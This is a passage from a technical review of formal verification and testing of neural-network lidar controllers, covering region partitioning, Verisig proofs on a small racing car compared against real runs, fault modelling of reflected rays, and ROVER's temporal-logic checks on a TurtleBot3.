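Both methods give the network the system's state directly. Verifying a lidar controller also requires the function g, which predicts the scan at each pose. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) shows how to compute g when all the obstacles on the map have straight edges.

If a beam hits a wall at an angle α from the perpendicular, its range reading is

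r = d / cos α

where d is the robot's perpendicular distance from the wall. As long as the robot keeps the same heading, α is constant and r changes in proportion to d. A beam at 60° from the perpendicular, for example, becomes 2 cm shorter for every centimetre the robot moves towards the wall. The reading is therefore a linear function of the robot's position plus a constant, until the beam reaches the end of the wall and jumps to another surface.

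To find where these jumps occur, the program draws a line from every corner on the map, in the direction opposite to each beam, until the line hits an obstacle. These lines and the obstacles' edges divide the floor into regions. Within a region, each beam hits the same edge wherever the robot is, so one linear formula gives the entire scan.

The rest of the method uses these regions to build a finite model of the drive:

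1. Each region, combined with an interval for every other variable, such as speed, becomes one abstract state.
2. A solver checks whether the controller could move the robot from some point in one abstract state to some point in another. Like NeuralSAT, it learns from combinations of active and inactive ReLU units that turn out to be impossible.
3. The program marks every abstract state that touches an obstacle as unsafe, then every state that can lead to an unsafe one, and repeats this until nothing changes.

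A robot that starts in any remaining state never collides, however long it drives. The method may reject some safe starting points, because it treats a whole abstract state as unsafe if any point in it is dangerous.

Dividing the floor into regions is fast. For a map with 12 corners, 38 beams produced 2,418 regions in about half a second, and 298 beams produced 142,487 regions in 87 seconds. In Sun and colleagues' results, the number of regions grows roughly with the square of the number of beams, although they describe the growth as exponential.

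Analysing the network takes much longer. In one region, only 11 of the 4.3 billion on-off combinations of a 32-neuron network were possible, and the solver found them in 2.8 seconds. For a network with two hidden layers and 102 neurons, finding the possible combinations in one region took 293 seconds. With this preparation done, checking one possible movement between regions took 11 seconds instead of more than an hour. At that rate of 293 seconds per region, preparing all 2,418 regions would take about eight days. The reported times are for these separate steps, not for the analysis of a complete map.

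The fixed heading is a serious restriction for a steering controller. It suits a drone that always faces the same way, but when a robot turns, α changes and the formula is no longer linear. A TurtleBot3 that made exact 30° turns from a known heading would be an exception. Its beams are 30° apart, so they would point in only 12 directions, and one division of the floor would work for every heading. The distance and angle to the target would still need approximation, because they are not linear functions of the robot's position.

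Sun and colleagues assume perfect range readings and leave lidar errors to future work. The same solver should handle bounded errors, since each range reading would have to lie within an interval around its predicted value instead of equalling it. These intervals would allow more movements between regions, so fewer starting points would remain safe.

### The racing car study

Ivanov and colleagues let the heading change and tested the result on a real car. The car is a tenth of normal size and drives around a square of hallways with only right-hand turns. Its lidar returns 1,081 rays over 270°, but most of the controllers used 21. The researchers limited the range to 5 m because their lidar was unreliable beyond that.

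The networks have two hidden layers of 64 or 128 units and output a continuous steering angle of up to 15° to either side, ten times a second. The throttle is fixed, which gives a top speed of about 2.4 m/s. The researchers modelled the motion with the usual equations for a vehicle that steers with its front wheels:

rate of turn = (v / L) · tan δ

where v is the speed, δ the steering angle and L = 0.45 m the distance between the axles. At 15° the tightest turn has a radius of about 1.7 m, so the car has to begin a corner early.

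The lidar model creates branches even when steering is continuous and the choice of action creates none. In a corner, a ray can hit any of up to four walls. If the car's pose is uncertain, a ray near the edge of a wall may hit either that wall or the next one, and the analysis has to follow both cases. According to Ivanov and colleagues, this makes the complexity grow exponentially with the number of rays. Rays nearly parallel to a wall add uncertainty because of the sensitivity to heading described earlier.

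The researchers tried to prove that the car stays more than 30 cm from the walls for seven seconds, from any starting point in a 20 cm range across the hallway. In that time, the controller makes about 70 decisions and the car takes one corner. They used Verisig, the only available tool in which they could encode the lidar model. To keep the approximation accurate, they divided the starting range into slices 5 mm wide, and used 2 mm and then 1 mm slices if the proof failed.

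The table combines the proofs with the results on the real car. DDPG and TD3 are training algorithms for continuous actions. The researchers trained three controllers for each 21-ray design and ran each one on the car ten times with most reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered.

| Training and network | Rays | Controllers proved safe | Average time per slice | Safe runs, covered | Safe runs, uncovered |
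|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 units per layer | 21 | 2 of 3 | 1.1 to 1.6 hours | 28 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| DDPG, 128 units | 21 | 2 of 3 | 4.5 to 4.7 hours | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| TD3, 64 units | 21 | 3 of 3 | 1.3 to 2.4 hours | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| TD3, 128 units | 21 | 3 of 3 | 3.8 to 6.4 hours | 27 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| TD3, 64 units | 41 | 98 of 100 slices of one controller | 3.3 hours | Not tested | Not tested |
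| TD3, 128 units | 41 | 0 of 1 | Did not finish | Not tested | Not tested |
| TD3, 64 and 128 units | 61 | 0 of 2 | Did not finish | Not tested | Not tested |

The uncovered runs add up to 72 safe ones out of 120, which corrects the figure of 76 given earlier.

Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification can handle around 40 rays, or less than 4% of a full scan. Even at 41 rays the proof is incomplete, because they stopped two of the 100 slices after 24 hours. Checking seven seconds of driving for the other 98 slices took nearly two weeks of processor time in total.

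A faster neural network verifier would not have helped much, because the network accounted for only 5% to 20% of the verification time. The models of the car and its lidar took up the rest. The single-decision queries described earlier, by contrast, involve only the network.

### Agreement with the real car

When Ivanov and colleagues kept the car still at a known pose, over 90% of the rays that were not reflected came within 5 cm of the model's prediction. They report that verification correlated strongly with safe performance when the reflective surfaces were covered.

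The results show that the model was fairly accurate, but they don't show that passing the proof made a controller safer. The ten controllers that passed were safe in 90 of 100 covered runs, while the two that failed were safe in 19 of 20. A failed proof may only mean that the approximation was too coarse. The proofs also assumed exact range readings, so they don't formally cover even the 5 cm differences that the researchers measured.

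With the surfaces uncovered, a controller's safety depended more on its training algorithm than on whether it had passed verification. TD3 controllers were safe in 50 of 60 runs and DDPG controllers in 22 of 60. The four DDPG controllers that passed verification were safe in 14 of 40 runs, about the same rate as the two that failed, which were safe in 8 of 20.

The researchers also suggest that a controller is more sensitive to its inputs if its proof needs smaller slices. The seven controllers that passed with 5 mm slices were safe in 52 of 70 uncovered runs, compared with 20 of 50 for the other five. But six of the seven used TD3, so these runs can't separate the effect of slice size from that of the training algorithm.

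The crashes happened because several neighbouring rays near a corner reflected off shiny surfaces, so the scan showed an opening that did not exist. The researchers reproduced this in simulation by removing five rays at random around the turn. The table compares the four controllers for which they reported the result.

| Controller | Safe simulated runs with five rays missing | Safe real runs, uncovered |
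|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 units, first controller | 24% | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 units, second controller | 51% | 4 of 10 |
| TD3, 64 units, first controller | 75% | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 units, first controller | 83% | 9 of 10 |

The controllers ranked in nearly the same order under simulated faults as under real ones, although all four had passed the fault-free proof. A simple test with missing rays was therefore more informative about this hallway than the proof. Four controllers are a small sample, but the test takes little effort, and an engineer could run it before spending days on verification.

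Ivanov and colleagues could not train a controller that tolerated these faults, even with two standard methods, varying the starting conditions and adding measurement noise during training. A missing ray changes a reading far more than ordinary noise does. The researchers suggest trying recurrent networks, which could use earlier scans to help predict what a missing ray should have shown.

### What later work has scaled

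Later studies of the same car treated noise better but still used 21 rays. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* added uniform noise to the distance measured by each ray. Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) examined the reflected rays again in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*.

Waite and colleagues trained a classifier on the scans recorded in the original experiments. For a given pose, it predicts which of the 21 rays will fail, and the fault model sets those rays to maximum range. A second network, the denoiser, estimates the clean scan and passes it to the controller. The researchers then used Verisig to prove that the car with its denoiser drives safely under the modelled faults.

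A neural network that models such faults directly, by outputting noisy scans, is continuous. It can therefore only change a reading from 1 m, the true distance to a wall, to the 5 m maximum if it can also produce every distance in between. Those false scans would make the proof harder. The classifier makes yes-or-no decisions, so a reading can jump from 1 m to 5 m without the intermediate values.

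The proof still depends on what the classifier learned from one hallway. The classifier predicts one pattern of failed rays for each pose and predicted scan, but a real surface may reflect a ray on one pass and not on the next. If someone moves a metal cabinet, the engineer has to record new scans, retrain the classifier and repeat the proof.

Other studies removed the limit on the number of steps. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) credits a 2021 method by Bacci and colleagues as the first to prove that a neural controller keeps a system in a safe region indefinitely, although Sun and colleagues' backward search also has no time limit. The 2024 study's method also has no step limit, and it builds its model by querying the trained controller and following every action with a probability above zero.

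Two methods described earlier do not use the map, but they prove less. The sliding-window check covers 12 turns in place by a TurtleBot3, and VIA's check covers a single control interval.

### ROVER's rules for a TurtleBot3

*ROVER* instead treats the controller as a black box, records complete drives, and checks whether each one obeys a set of temporal rules. This is meant to let a regulator check a controller without access to the network's weights. The controller is the one mentioned earlier, which takes 24 lidar readings and chooses among five turning rates, and the robot's forward speed stays constant.

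The rules use signal temporal logic, introduced earlier. For example, the rule against lingering near an obstacle is

□ (distance < 0.5 m → ◇[0,50] distance ≥ 0.5 m)

which requires the robot to move away within 50 time steps whenever it comes within 50 cm of an obstacle. The other two rules limit how long the robot may turn sharply and require it to reach the target within 800 steps. None of the three directly forbids a collision.

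The researchers recorded 100 runs, used the results to adjust the training reward, trained the controller further and checked it again.

| Rule | Runs that obeyed it before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No prolonged sharp turns | 9% | 36% |
| Reach the target in time | 18% | 54% |
| Don't linger near an obstacle | 45% | 67% |

These results come from tests, not proofs, although *ROVER* calls the process verification. The logic can be used to check exactly whether a recorded run obeyed a rule, but it gives no guarantee about unrecorded runs. The last rule was satisfied in 67 of 100 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 76% for the true rate. *ROVER* states that it does not address rare events or how well the sampled runs cover the possible ones.

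Some of the improvement may also come from extra training rather than the new reward. The first controller had trained for only 500 episodes, and the researchers describe it as under-trained. The second received a few hundred more episodes as well as the new reward. A third controller with the same extra training but the old reward would have separated the two effects.

The abstract reports a 27% improvement in smooth driving on the real TurtleBot3. That number matches the rise from 9% to 36% in the table, which appears to come from simulated runs. For the real robot, the study reports only that the retrained controller took a smoother path, and that it turned more often than in simulation.
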